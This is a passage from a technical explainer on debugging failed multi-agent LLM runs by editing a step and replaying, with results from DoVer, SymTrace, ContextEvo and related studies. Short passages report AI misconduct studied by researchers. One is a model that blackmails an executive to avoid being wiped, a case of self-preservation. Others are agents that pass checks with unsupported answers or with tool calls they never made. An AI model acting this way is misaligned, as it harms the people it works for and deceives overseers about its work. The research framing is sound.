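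The prediction should also cover how the agents get their answer. In one task that Luan and colleagues used, the agents had to find how often New Year's Eve was snowy in Chicago from 2014 to 2023. The pages they extracted didn't contain the data, but in a full rerun they still gave the accepted answer of 30%, while acknowledging that they had relied on general historical patterns. A developer who checked only the answer would have counted this as a repair. For the Yankees run, a better prediction is that White's row will be on the screen and the WebSurfer will report his name and at bats from it.

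### Five kinds of intervention

Shah writes a run as a sequence:

τ = [s₀, (a₁, o₁), (a₂, o₂), …, (aₙ, oₙ), y]

Here aₖ is the agent's action at step k, oₖ is the tool result, and y is a score between 0 and 1 for the outcome. The agent chooses aₖ based on sₖ, which contains its instructions, tool descriptions and full message history. The model, written π, makes this choice partly at random. An intervention changes one of these items and the system then regenerates everything after it, so the same intervention can lead to different outcomes.

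| Intervention | What changes at step k | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Redraw the decision | The same model chooses aₖ again from the same sₖ | Whether the bad decision was a chance event |
| Force an action | The developer supplies aₖ | Whether the rest of the run would have gone well after a different action |
| Replace a tool result | The developer supplies oₖ | Whether the information from the tool led to the mistake |
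| Edit the context | The developer changes sₖ | Whether something in the agent's input, or missing from it, led to the mistake |
| Swap the model | A different π takes over from step k | Whether another model would cope with the same situation |

Redrawing samples the agent's action again, whereas a no-change replay keeps the original action. If the WebSurfer names Jackson in nine redraws out of ten, something in its input or abilities is making the mistake likely, and the developer should look for it. If it names Jackson in only one out of ten, the original report was mostly bad luck, and rewriting the instruction may not help much.

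Forcing an action shows whether the team could have recovered, but not why the agent chose badly. If the developer forces a click on the walks column, for example, the replay can't show whether a clearer instruction would have led the WebSurfer to click there itself.

Swapping the model is the hardest of these edits to interpret. In Shah's version, the new model makes every decision from step k onward, so an improvement may come from any of those decisions. In a team, the developer could swap only the WebSurfer's model, but a stronger model might sort the table without being told to. The replay would then succeed whether the original problem was a vague instruction or a model that was poor at reading the table.

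### Three explanations of the Yankees failure

The table below gives an edit for each of the three errors that Epperson and colleagues describe in the Yankees run. All three apply to the invented record of step 31, in which the WebSurfer saw the rows from Blair to Munson and reported Jackson. Nobody has run these replays, so the results are hypothetical.

| Explanation | Edit | Result it predicts | Result that would count against it |
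|---|---|---|---|
| The Orchestrator's instructions are too vague | Edit the context: tell the WebSurfer to sort the table by walks, highest first | The WebSurfer sorts the table and reports White more often than without the edit | The WebSurfer sorts the table but names the wrong player as often as before |
| The WebSurfer can't read the table | Replace the tool result: show the table already sorted by walks, and keep the old instruction | The WebSurfer still reports a wrong player or number | The WebSurfer usually reports White and 519 |
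| The team defaults to a famous player | Replace the tool result: show the original rows, but with 90 walks for Blair | The WebSurfer still reports Jackson | The WebSurfer usually reports Blair |

The developer can give the WebSurfer a saved copy of the page with the rows reordered or one number changed.

In the original run, Jackson was both the famous name and the leader among the visible rows, so that run can't show which of these led to the report. Changing Blair's walks to 90 separates the two explanations, because fame would still lead to Jackson while the visible rows would lead to Blair. This edit can't produce the right answer, so the developer should count the names in the reports instead of the successes.

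No single edit can identify the cause. If the sorting instruction works, the original instruction may have been the problem, but the top row is also easier to read than a long table is to search, so the edit would also help a WebSurfer that reads tables badly. If the WebSurfer still fails with the sorted page and always answers "Jackson", the famous-player explanation fits at least as well as misreading, because misreading should produce a mixture of errors.

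The three edits are more informative together. If vague instructions caused the error, the answer should be White with the sorting instruction, White with the sorted page and Blair with the altered page. If the agent has a fixed habit of naming the star, the answer should be Jackson every time. If it can't read the table, the errors should be scattered. The results could also be mixed, since more than one explanation may be partly right.

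### Giving away the answer

An instruction to look up Roy White's at bats will probably produce 519, whatever went wrong in the original run. Smaller hints, such as "Check the players below Munson" or "don't assume it's Jackson", can do the same, and only someone who knew the answer would write them. A useful check is whether the edit would still make sense for another team and season. An instruction to sort by walks would, but those two hints wouldn't.

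The risk is greatest when the person or model writing the edit has seen the correct answer. Luan and colleagues keep the reference answer, the evaluator's verdict and any evidence derived from it out of their repair prompts. They also leave out the free-form explanation from the model that judges whether a step is suspicious. The prompt identifies the step, gives the symptom type and the evidence that fixed rules found in the trace, and instructs the agent to revise the step accordingly.

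Canale and Soulis restrict the correction. Their diagnoser learns that the run failed an automatic check, but not what the check found, and it can replace exactly one action. Some actions have text fields, such as the reason for a refund, which a diagnoser could use to tell the agent about a memo it hadn't read. The program therefore deletes the "reason" and "summary" fields and truncates other text, and the tool results never repeat anything the diagnoser wrote in these fields. A short hint might still fit in a truncated search query, but a full plan wouldn't. These rules suit tool calls better than messages between agents, because the wording of a message may be what the developer wants to test.

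### Changing several things at once

The Yankees edit that Epperson and colleagues use to illustrate added detail makes at least two changes. It adds the sorting step and replaces a search for the highest number with reading a single row. Someone who only wants the answer doesn't need to know which change helped, but a developer who wants to improve the Orchestrator's prompt does and should try the sorting step alone first.

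The same problem affects comparisons between debugging methods. Luan and colleagues tested a method that picks a step with visible symptoms and gives the agent advice based on them. It repaired 20% of their 536 failures with a single replay each. Replays from a random step repaired 4% and replays from the last step 1%, but in those the agent received only a generic request to recheck the requirements and correct any issue. Because both the step and the advice differed, Luan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't credit either one alone. Using the generic request at the steps the method picked would have shown how much the choice of step contributed.

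### Old text that survives the edit

An edit can also change too little, for example if the old instruction remains in the Orchestrator's history. A guess about Jackson could appear in even more places, including the task ledger, the plan and several earlier instructions. Before the replay, the developer can search every agent's saved state for the old text. To test what would have happened if the Orchestrator had written something else, they need to change every copy.

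After an edit removes an idea, the model may come up with it again. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) studied this in the written reasoning of single models, not in teams of agents. The researchers removed a sentence, let the model continue, and counted how many more times they had to intervene before the idea stopped returning. After a single removal, all kinds of sentence seemed about equally important to the outcome. When the researchers counted only continuations in which the idea never returned, sentences that set out a plan seemed more important than the others. Those continuations weren't a random sample, so some of the difference may come from how they were selected.

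If the developer deletes Jackson from the ledger and the Orchestrator names him again in its next plan, the replay hasn't shown what the team would do without the guess. The developer should check the continuation for that guess before interpreting the result.

### Requests the agent can't carry out

In another of Ma and colleagues' cases, the agents needed a link at the bottom of an article. The edited instruction told the WebSurfer to jump straight to the end of the page, but it had no action for that, so it scrolled down one screen and never reached the link. Ma and colleagues class this replay as inconclusive because the agents never carried out the correction.

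They later gave the WebSurfer a scroll-to-bottom action and improved its handling of PDFs. Editing the Orchestrator's messages was then enough to solve three tasks that had been inconclusive. It therefore helps to read the agent's list of tools before writing an edit, and to confirm from the new trace that the agent carried it out. Even the sorting instruction could run into this problem, because the WebSurfer gets only one browser action per instruction and might stop after a first click that sorts the column from lowest to highest.

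### Hand-written and resampled text

An edit may also introduce text the model would never have written at that point. Macar and colleagues tested whether this matters. In their main scenario, a model acting as a company's email assistant learns that an executive plans to wipe it and is having an affair, and it sometimes blackmails the executive. The researchers inserted sentences into the model's reasoning that expressed doubt, ethical concerns or other reasons to reconsider.

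Some of the sentences were hand-written, and others came from other models or from the same model in a different context. For comparison, the researchers had the model generate many possible next sentences at the chosen point and kept those with the intended meaning, a method they call resampling.

Hand-written sentences mostly had close to no effect on how often the model chose blackmail. Resampled sentences had larger effects, and in some cases eliminated it. The researchers also recorded how often the model simply carried on as if the inserted sentence weren't there:

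| Scenario | Hand-written sentences ignored | Resampled sentences ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | 24.5% | 11.4% |
| Whistleblowing | 14.0% | 7.1% |
| Mathematics problems | 9.2% | 32.3% |

Mathematics was the exception on this measure, perhaps because a correction to a calculation depends less on its context. In the blackmail scenario, the hand-written sentences were fairly generic, such as "Actually, I'm not sure about this", and better ones might have had more effect. But sentences that an automated agent wrote using the model's own word probabilities also had less effect than resampled ones.

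These experiments involved one model's private reasoning, so they are only indirect evidence about messages between agents. The WebSurfer always receives its instructions from outside, so a hand-written one may not seem out of place. The problem is probably worse when a developer rewrites an agent's own earlier words, such as the Orchestrator's plan.

A developer can borrow the method by resampling the Orchestrator's instruction 20 times, choosing a version that mentions sorting, and continuing from there. They should choose it before seeing how any continuation turns out. If none of the 20 mentions sorting, the Orchestrator is unlikely to produce such an instruction with its current prompt, but the developer can still write one by hand to test whether better wording would help.

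## Automating diagnosis, edit and rerun

The eight people who tried to steer failed runs with AGDebugger had half an hour each and made 24 edits in total. DoVer, which Ma and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, uses language models to do the same work. It tested 234 edits on failed Magentic-One runs, replaying each three times. Depending on the dataset, 18% to 28% of the replays reached the right answer. On the two harder datasets, most of DoVer's explanations were neither confirmed nor ruled out, and there were no unedited replays for comparison.

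### DoVer's four stages

1. **Split the run.** A model reads the log and marks the first plan and every major revision of it. These marks divide the run into trials. Trying a different link in the search results doesn't count as a new plan.
2. **Propose a faulty step.** For each trial, a model names an agent, a step and a reason, using a version of the numbered whole-trace prompt that Ma and colleagues had tested on Who&When.
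3. **Write an edit.** Another prompt asks for the smallest change that would fix the problem. The model sees the task, the proposed explanation, the faulty step and the two steps before it. It can rewrite the Orchestrator's plan or its instruction to another agent, but it can't change an agent's tools or code.
4. **Replay.** An adapted version of AGDebugger restores the checkpoint, inserts the new text and lets the team continue, three times per edit.

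Splitting the run gives the diagnoser less to read and gives each failed strategy its own edit. If the Yankees team had searched the web, replanned and then tried a Python library, DoVer would have tested one edit to the search and another to the code.

The third stage has a serious weakness as a test, because the model that writes the edit also sees the task's correct answer and may reveal it in the edit. Ma and colleagues don't report how often this happened. A developer with only a user's complaint would have to run this stage without the answer, and might get worse results.

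GPT-4o ran the agents and wrote the diagnoses and edits, while GPT-5 judged the results. The success rates are therefore out of date, but the method doesn't depend on either model.

### The progress score

An edit can help without producing the right answer, for example if the team gets past the step where it was stuck and then fails at a later one. To measure this, a model turns the benchmark's human-written solution into at most five milestones, and another prompt checks which ones a run achieved. If A(τ) is the number achieved in the original run, A(τ̃) the number in the edited run and K the total, then:

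progress = (A(τ̃) − A(τ)) / K

The score ranges from −1 to 1. Suppose the Yankees question had three milestones: open the 1977 batting table, identify White, and read his at bats. The original run achieved only the first. If an edited run also identified White but copied the wrong number, its score would be (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. A negative score means the edited run achieved fewer milestones than the original.

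### The four verdicts

GPT-5 also compares the two traces and decides whether the agents carried out the edit. DoVer combines this with the outcomes of the three replays:

- **Validated:** at least two of the three replays succeed.
- **Partially validated:** fewer than two succeed, but in at least two the agents carry out the edit and make at least 20% progress.
- **Refuted:** fewer than two succeed, and in at least two the agents carry out the edit but make less progress than that.
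- **Inconclusive:** anything else.

(The paper describes the limit for a refuted explanation as progress that "does not exceed 20%", which overlaps with partial validation at exactly 20%. One milestone out of five is exactly 20%, and Ma and colleagues count an advance of one milestone as partial validation.)

DoVer counts an explanation as refuted only if there is evidence that the agents followed the edit, but it doesn't require that evidence to count an explanation as validated. If the WebSurfer ignored an instruction to sort the table and found White some other way in two replays out of three, DoVer would still count the explanation as validated.

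### Results by dataset

Ma and colleagues used the Magentic-One tasks from Who&When, 45 more questions from GAIA's easiest level, and GSMPlus, a set of mathematics problems. For the mathematics problems, they used an AG2 team of agents that solve problems, run code and check results, with a manager that chooses which agent speaks next.

| Dataset | Failed tasks | Tasks with an edit | Edits tested | Replays that succeeded | Average progress |
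|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench tasks from Who&When | 26 | 23 | 72 | 17.6% | 0% |
| GAIA tasks from Who&When | 26 | 25 | 99 | 17.6% | +8.8% |
| Other easy GAIA tasks | 26 | 25 | 63 | 27.5% | +15.7% |
| GSMPlus | 214 | 141 | 198 | 49.0% | not measured |

The success rates count each replay of a trial separately. A task with four trials got four edits and twelve replays, so it counted twelve times. The share of tasks that DoVer could repair with at least one edit may be higher than the rate in the table, or lower if a few tasks account for most of the successes.

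The mathematics result also leaves out 73 of the 214 failed problems, for which DoVer produced no edit, usually because the model wrongly concluded that there was no mistake. The paper's conclusion that DoVer "recovers 49% of failures" on this dataset is therefore too strong. The agents had also solved 91% of the 2,400 problems at the first attempt, so many of their failures may have been slips that a plain retry would have fixed as often as DoVer did.

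On AssistantBench, average progress was about zero even though some edits clearly helped, so other edits probably moved the team further from the answer.

Ma and colleagues gave verdicts for the three Magentic-One datasets:

| Dataset | Validated | Partially validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench tasks from Who&When | 15.3% | 4.2% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
| GAIA tasks from Who&When | 16.2% | 5.1% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
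| Other easy GAIA tasks | 34.9% | 12.7% | 23.8% | 28.6% |

On the two sets from Who&When, 105 of the 171 explanations were inconclusive, mainly, it seems, because the agents often couldn't or didn't follow the edit. The easier GAIA tasks had far fewer inconclusive cases, which is consistent with this, since a team that can do most of a task is more likely to be able to follow a new instruction.

The paper's comparison of DoVer with two simpler methods is hard to interpret. In the first method, a model criticized the final answer and rewrote it. In the second, the agents received the criticism as an extra message and had one more round to respond. Neither method repaired any of the 26 failed GAIA tasks from Who&When. This supports the idea that feedback at the end of a long run comes too late, but DoVer had about 300 replays, and a model that knew the answer wrote its edits.

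The choice of model for the diagnoses and edits made less difference than one might expect. When Ma and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, the share of replays that succeeded fell from 17.6% to 16.9%. With the much smaller Qwen3-8B, it was 11.3%, or 14.3% after they added three worked examples of a good edit to the prompt. The agents still ran on GPT-4o, so their ability to use better instructions may have been the main limit on success.

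### What the verdicts look like in single cases

The clearest success was on the task from the four-trial run described earlier, which required the agents to find a picture in a NASA archive. In the new run, the WebSurfer again scrolled through the archive without finding the right entries. DoVer's edit told it to restrict the search to August 1–7, 2015, and look for "city lights" or "horizon". The team found a picture of the city of Marquette, then the Marquette Building in Chicago and its architects, Holabird & Roche. The edit doesn't mention the city, the building or the architects, so it seems more like a better search strategy than a disguised answer.

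A partially validated case is less convincing. The question was when Apple's stock first went above $50 according to Google Finance, without adjusting for stock splits. The team had stalled while looking into Alpha Vantage, another price source, and the edit sent it to that company's homepage to check what data was available. It reached the page, but script errors and trouble with the access key stopped it. Ma and colleagues count this as progress on the right source, although the question was about Google Finance data.

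DoVer used three replays to test the refuted Tri-Rail explanation, although the WebSurfer had already opened the file in question. An extra step before any replay could prevent this by asking a model whether the original run already contains the proposed action, which would take little compute.

In the inconclusive case of the article with a link at the bottom, the scroll action was missing, and DoVer's edit also didn't match its diagnosis. The diagnosis was that the Orchestrator had got stuck in planning and never called on the WebSurfer, but the edit told the WebSurfer to jump to the end of the page instead of scrolling bit by bit. If the WebSurfer had been able to do this and the team had succeeded twice, DoVer would have marked the planning explanation as validated. An automated debugger therefore also needs to check that the edit matches the diagnosis, especially when separate prompts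 produce the two.

### Checking that the agents carried out the edit

DoVer's check is a judgment by a model that reads both traces. For many edits, a developer can check the tool log instead, which is more reliable. If the instruction was to sort the batting table by walks, the log should contain a click on that column, and the next page content should have the highest number of walks in the first row. The WebSurfer's own report is weaker evidence, because the WebSurfer could say it had sorted the table after a click that did nothing.

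It's best to write this test before the replay, along with the prediction, and to apply it to successful replays as well as failed ones. The four possible combinations mean different things:

| | The team succeeds | The team fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Edit carried out** | The edit may have helped | The edit wasn't enough |
| **Edit not carried out** | The success came some other way | The replay didn't test the explanation |

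It is also useful to know when an agent often fails to carry out edited instructions. Ma and colleagues went through the inconclusive GAIA traces and found two recurring weaknesses in the WebSurfer. It could scroll only one screen at a time, and it produced empty summaries of PDFs. Fixing both made the three undecided tasks solvable. The instructions that the agent kept failing to follow revealed these weaknesses faster than any rewording of the Orchestrator's messages would have.

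### REFLECT and AgentDebug

DoVer stops after giving each explanation a verdict. *REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the result of the replay to improve the diagnosis. The method picks a candidate step, writes a patch specific to the suspected error, and replays the run with the patch. If the outcome changes from failure to success, the diagnoser compares the failed and repaired runs to decide on its final answer. In the Yankees run, for instance, comparing the two traces might show that the patched report was right only because the table was now sorted, which would direct attention to the instruction.

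REFLECT is meant for silent failures, where nothing in the run signals an error. On four benchmarks of multi-step reasoning, it located errors more accurately than other methods using the same diagnosing model, with the largest gains on traces of structured tool calls. Lin and colleagues report that it also helps locate errors when the correct answer isn't available. That would make it more practical than DoVer for failures in production, although without an answer it's harder to know whether a replay has succeeded.

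In *Where LLM Agents Fail and How They Can Learn From Failures*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) sort agents' mistakes into memory, reflection, planning, action and system-level problems such as tool failures or step limits. They labelled failed runs from GAIA, simulated household tasks and a simulated online shop. Their method, *AgentDebug*, looks for the root cause among these errors and gives the agent feedback on it for another attempt. They report improvements over other methods of 24% in getting the whole diagnosis right, 17% in finding the faulty step, and up to 26% in task success. Because these figures are gains rather than repair rates, they can't be compared directly with DoVer's.

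*AgentDebugX*, a follow-up by Zhu, Ye and colleagues, turns this into an open-source toolkit with four stages: detect, attribute, recover and rerun. Its diagnoser first reads the whole run for an overview, then investigates particular parts over several turns. According to the paper, existing monitoring tools replay traces but give developers little help finding the root cause or turning a diagnosis into a repair.

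None of the papers on these methods reports a no-change replay from the same step. Canale and Soulis make this point about REFLECT, AgentDebug and AgentDebugX, and it applies to DoVer too. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) comes closer to a proper control. Its system uses fixed checks to flag suspicious runs, rolls each one back to a checkpoint and tries several kinds of repair from the same prefix. One of these, sampling again with no advice, rescued 16% of the flagged runs. A repair directed at the located error raised success across all 120 runs from 52% to 73% and broke none of the runs that had been correct. Counting broken runs matters on live tasks because a repair system will sometimes interrupt an agent that was doing fine.

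### From one repaired run to a lasting fix

*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), an overview of agent debugging, distinguishes between correcting the current run and keeping the agent from repeating the mistake. To prevent a repeat, the developer has to change something that future runs will use, such as an agent's standing prompt, a tool, or the code that assembles a model's input.

The Yankees edit could become any of these:

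- **Prompt:** The Orchestrator's standing instructions could tell it to have a table sorted whenever a question asks for the highest or lowest value.
- **Tool:** The WebSurfer could get a single action that sorts a table by a named column, so that it doesn't need several clicks.
- **Context:** The browser's output could include a note such as "rows 1 to 20 of 36, sorted by surname", so that the agent knows it has seen only part of the table.

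A successful replay with a sorting instruction supports the first change more directly than the other two. The developer would need more replays to learn whether the note alone is enough.

The fix also has to be general. *RESKILL* (2026) describes a system that edits an agent's skill file, a set of reusable instructions, after a failed run. In one prompt, the model must give a few distinct explanations of the failure, each with evidence from the trace, without suggesting a repair yet. In another, it must propose one small edit that could prevent the same type of failure, preferring reusable rules to a plan for a single episode. A reusable rule would be something like "sort the column before reading the maximum", rather than "look for Roy White".

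A sensible rule can still do harm on other tasks. An Orchestrator that always asks for sorting might waste steps on tables that can't be sorted, or lose the order that another question depends on. The developer needs to test the change both on new tasks and on tasks that the team already gets right. *DAAF* (2026) reports results for both kinds of test. It traces a failure to an editable part of the system, such as one attribute of one component, and keeps versions of each part so that a bad change can be reversed. On held-out telecom tasks, its fixes recovered 63% of the failures and broke 3% of the tasks that had worked before.

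Ma and colleagues did not test their new scrolling and PDF tools in this way. The three tasks that became solvable were among those that had led them to build the tools, and the agents still needed DoVer's edited messages to solve them. The tools probably help with other tasks, but the paper doesn't measure this.

The researchers wrote the fixed checks in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* from one set of failures, then applied them unchanged to runs by a different model, Llama 3.1 8B. The checks caught all 110 of its failures and flagged none of its ten successes. This is good evidence that they work for another model, but the runs used the same 120 tasks as before, so the checks were not tested on new tasks.

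### ContextEvo: changing what the model sees

ContextEvo, described in *Beyond Skill Evolution* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), applies the whole cycle of diagnosis, edit and rerun to one kind of lasting fix. It leaves the model unchanged and edits its context policy, the rules for what information reaches the model at each step. If *I* is everything that has entered the system by step *t* and P is the policy, the model M receives the context cₜ = P(*I*) and chooses its action aₜ from that. The policy has three parts: how new information enters, how the system keeps or summarizes old information, and how agents share information.

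ContextEvo looks for four kinds of problem: the information the model needed was missing, degraded, buried under other text or mixed with misleading material. In the invented Yankees record, White's row was missing when the WebSurfer made its report. A diagnosis consists of the kind of problem, the part of the policy responsible and the evidence for both.

ContextEvo first looks for evidence by comparing successful and failed runs. If that doesn't settle the question, it restores the run to one decision and samples the model's next action several times with the original context and several times with an edited one. This takes little compute because it never continues to the end of the task, and it includes the unedited comparison that DoVer lacks. But it measures only whether the next action looks better, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show an effect on the final result.

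A model then writes a limited change to the policy, and the agent runs the development tasks again to provide evidence for another round. Li and colleagues did two rounds and kept some tasks out of the process for testing. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the model, the scores on those held-out tasks were:

| Held-out tasks | Original policy | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long terminal tasks | 40.4% | 43.1% | 45.0% |
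| Software projects | 72.3% | 75.4% | 75.4% |
| Difficult web-search questions | 82.7% | 81.6% | 85.7% |

All three scores rose, but not by much. The percentages imply that the new policy solved two more of the 65 software tasks and three more of the 98 search questions, which could easily be chance. (The terminal tasks give partial credit, so they don't translate into a count.)

With another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, the first round raised the score on the search questions used to develop the policy from 35.5% to 46.1%, but lowered it on held-out questions from 39.8% to 33.7%. A developer who tested the change only on the failures that prompted it would have kept a policy that made the agent worse at new questions. The second round brought the held-out score back to 40 correct answers out of 98, about the same as the original 39.

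Replay seems to help prevent this. When Li and colleagues removed it for the terminal tasks, the score on the development tasks rose slightly from 47.0% to 48.6%, but the held-out score fell from 43.1% to 35.3%. Without replay, the system may have accepted explanations that fitted the old failures but had little to do with their cause. However, there were only about 26 held-out terminal tasks, and removing the comparison across runs, which should also have lowered the held-out score, raised it by about a point. Differences of this size are therefore not very reliable.

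Writing lessons from the development runs into skill files worked less well in the same setting. It lowered the average score across all 46 terminal tasks from 0.417 to 0.370. One reason was that the agent often didn't open the files. It read a skill in only 20 of the 44 runs that the researchers could inspect. In other runs, it followed the skill's local checks and neglected the rest of the task. A rule that the agent must look up at the right moment is a weaker fix than a change to what it receives automatically.

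Fixes also may not carry over to other kinds of work. The policy developed on terminal tasks helped both models on those tasks but lowered their scores on the software projects and had mixed effects on web search. The fix for the Yankees failure could sensibly be tested on other questions that require reading long tables on the web, including some that the team already answers correctly. A good result would justify keeping the sorting rule for such questions, but not adding it to every agent's prompt.

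## Telling a repair from a lucky rerun

A single success after an edit proves little, because agents' results vary a good deal between identical attempts.

### How much results vary without an edit

*WatchPoint* (2026) describes a system that tries out a web application and reports problems to the coding agent that built it. The system acts only after the agent's first attempt has failed, so it can't affect first attempts. But when the researchers ran the same agent with and without the system, both times at temperature zero, the first-attempt results differed on 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%). They attribute this mainly to the tools, since a server that started slowly or a command that timed out could change what the agent did next. Some of the differences resulted from earlier ones, because each project stopped at the first task the agent couldn't complete.

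In another part of the study, people tried the application after a failed attempt and typed comments for the agent. One tester wrote only "I think it's fine", and the next attempt passed. The agent had also received the error messages from the automated tests, so the comment probably didn't cause the pass. The retry failed after the same comment on another task.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times on each of 500 software tasks. One agent solved 34.4% of the tasks in an average attempt. It would solve 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% in all five. On about 37% of the tasks, then, five attempts would give some successes and some failures. A developer who took a failed run on one of those tasks, made an edit that had no effect and tried again could easily see the rerun succeed.

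The differences can start small. On one Django task, two runs at temperature zero were identical for the first 93 tokens. Then one continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first agent searched a single file and later put its patch in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

*CausalOdyssey* (2026) includes an accidental placebo test. One agent ranks possible rare diseases for a patient, and other agents then check and explain the ranking but can't change it. The researchers removed these later agents one at a time and reran the team on 624 patients. Removing one of them seemed to improve the ranking's accuracy by 2.4 percentage points (p = 0.063), but only because the ranking agent had run again and produced different scores.

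### What SymTrace's repair study found

Luan and colleagues measured the same kind of variation in the three agent systems they used to test SymTrace, their tool for replaying a run from recorded results. They repeated 54 successful runs three times each. Of the 162 repeats, 85 failed, and 39 of the 54 tasks failed at least once.

This is partly a selection effect. Runs chosen because they succeeded tend to do worse when repeated, because some of them were lucky. Likewise, some runs chosen because they failed were unlucky, and these tend to improve on a second attempt whatever the developer changes.

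Luan and colleagues then compared six ways of repairing their 536 failures:

| Method | Attempts allowed | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Full rerun with no advice | Up to 3 | 37 (6.90%) |
| Full rerun with self-reflection | Up to 3 | 23 (4.29%) |
| Full rerun with a critic | Up to 3 | 20 (3.73%) |
| Replay with an edit at a flagged step | 1 | 108 (20.15%) |
| Replay with an edit at a random step | 1 | 20 (3.73%) |
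| Replay with an edit at the last step | 1 | 7 (1.31%) |

In self-reflection, the team was shown its failed answer and asked to consider what might be wrong before starting again. The critic was a fixed paragraph of instructions to verify assumptions and check evidence, with nothing specific to the failure. On all three systems, both methods did slightly worse than simply trying again, although none of the differences was statistically significant.

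One edit at a flagged step repaired nearly three times as many failures as up to three full reruns. The edit had the highest repair rate on each system, though the lead was much bigger on CrewAI (25.0% against 3.8%) than on AG2 (16.4% against 8.2%). On AG2, full reruns repaired ten failures that the edit didn't.

This is good evidence that the method as a whole works better than rerunning. But the choice of step and the wording of the advice changed together, so the results can't show which of them helped.

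The study also doesn't report how often an unedited replay from the flagged step would have reached the right answer. In its reproduction experiment, which replayed runs without repair advice, the same failure recurred 80.78% of the time, so at most about 19% of replays could have succeeded, which is uncomfortably close to 20.15%. The true figure is probably much lower, since many replays failed in a new way and edits at random steps rarely worked, but the published results aren't enough to confirm this.

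Some runs also seem to have been set up incorrectly. Two of the paper's four example failures contain an unfilled placeholder where the shopping site's address should be. In one, the agent tried to open the placeholder, got an error and gave a refund of 58.99 instead of 406.53. More attempts wouldn't have fixed the address. The paper also lists only 254 API calls for CrewAI's full reruns, although the 177 failures that stayed unrepaired should have had 531 attempts in total. Either the count misses many calls or many attempts ended almost immediately. The low success rate of full reruns may therefore be partly due to the setup, so it shouldn't be taken as typical of other teams.

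### When the accepted answer is still unsupported

A control shows whether the edited replays succeed more often, but not whether the agents now do the work properly. In the Chicago snow case mentioned earlier, the plain rerun counted as a repair although its answer of 30% wasn't based on the required observations. The teams with self-reflection and the critic also lacked those observations, but they said they couldn't determine the rate, and the benchmark marked them wrong.

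This also happens outside web research. *AgentLens* (2026) examines 122 coding-agent runs that produced passing patches but scored poorly on process quality. In 68%, the agent had either tried one thing after another until something worked or made an incomplete fix that the visible tests didn't catch. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes 32 airline customer-service runs in which GPT-5 received full marks although a model judge had flagged a procedural violation. The researchers reviewed all 32 and confirmed the violation in 30. In some, the customer had confirmed a cancellation or transfer but the agent never made the tool call.

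So a run should count as a success only if the fault under test is gone. The earlier prediction for the Yankees run applied this rule by requiring White's row to be on the screen.

### Why the control must start from the same step

Canale and Soulis compare each correction with a replay that changes nothing, which they call a placebo. The comparison accounts for the agent's chance of recovering without help and for any effect of stopping and restarting it, such as a reloaded web page.

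A full rerun isn't a substitute because, as Li and colleagues point out, it may diverge for reasons unrelated to the change.

Even unedited replays can be a misleading baseline for judging an edit if they start from a different step of the same run. Canale and Soulis selected 62 failed runs that rarely recovered when replayed unedited from the first irreversible action, such as a refund or an email. On average, 3.5% of those replays succeeded, compared with 27.7% when they replayed the same runs unedited from random steps. Some of this gap comes from selecting runs that had done badly in a small number of replays, but a developer who used 3.5% as the baseline for an edit at another step could still greatly overestimate the edit's effect.

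In one of these runs, unedited replays succeeded zero times out of five from step 34, three times from step 42 and once from step 43. Five replays per step are too few to estimate these rates well. At step 42, one model proposed a different refund, and all five replays with that edit failed. Without the unedited replays for comparison, the edit would seem to have had no effect, when it may have made success less likely.

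According to *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026), a method called AED also retries the original action as a control where the system supports it.

### The chance of passing a two-out-of-three rule

DoVer, the automated debugger described earlier, counts an explanation as validated if at least two of three edited replays succeed. Suppose an unedited replay succeeds with probability *p*, and the edit has no effect. There are three ways to get exactly two successes and one way to get three, so the chance that the useless edit passes is:

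3p²(1 − p) + p³

If each replay has an independent probability *p* of succeeding by luck, the chance that at least two of three succeed is 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³. That is 2.8% when *p* is 0.10, 18.8% when *p* is 0.277 (the average from random steps in Canale and Soulis's runs), and 50% when *p* is 0.5. Requiring two successes in three is fairly strict for a team of agents that almost never recovers by luck, but nearly worthless for one that often does. The developer needs unedited replays to know which kind of team they have.

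This makes DoVer's results hard to interpret. On the two harder datasets, 17.6% of the edited replays succeeded. If all the edits were useless and every replay had the same 17.6% chance of success, about 8% of the explanations would still pass the rule. DoVer validated 15% of the explanations on one dataset and 16% on the other, which looks better than chance.

But the chances of success were almost certainly unequal, since some tasks are easier to recover than others. Suppose a quarter of the replay points had a 70% chance and the rest had none. The average would still be about 17.5%, but nearly 20% of useless edits would pass. Some of DoVer's edits clearly helped, as in the NASA picture case, but we can't tell how many from the share of validated explanations.

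### Comparing edited and unedited replays

If a developer replays the original and edited versions five times each, Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed, assuming the edit had no effect.

One of Canale and Soulis's runs failed because an email to a customer was missing or incomplete. A model proposed sending a corrected email at step 43, and the agent then succeeded in all five replays, compared with one of five unedited replays. If the edit made no difference, the six successes were equally likely to fall on any six of the ten replays, which gives 210 possible arrangements. In five of these, all the edited replays and one unedited replay succeed. In another five, all the unedited replays and one edited replay succeed. The two-sided p-value is therefore 10/210, or about 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

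Another model proposed a very similar email, and four of its five replays succeeded. Compared with the same one success out of five, that gives a p-value of 52/252, or about 0.21. With just one fewer success, a result that passes the usual test becomes one that falls far short. In all, nine models proposed an email at this step, and 43 of their 45 replays succeeded, which is much stronger evidence that the email was the right repair than either result alone.

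Three replays of each version are too few to pass this test, because even three successes against none gives a p-value of 0.10. With four replays of each, four successes against none gives 0.03.

A team that fails all five unedited replays may still be able to recover without an edit. A team with a 45% chance of success on each replay would fail five times in a row about 5% of the time.

How many replays the developer needs depends mostly on how much the edit helps. These are approximate numbers for an 80% chance of getting a p-value below 0.05:

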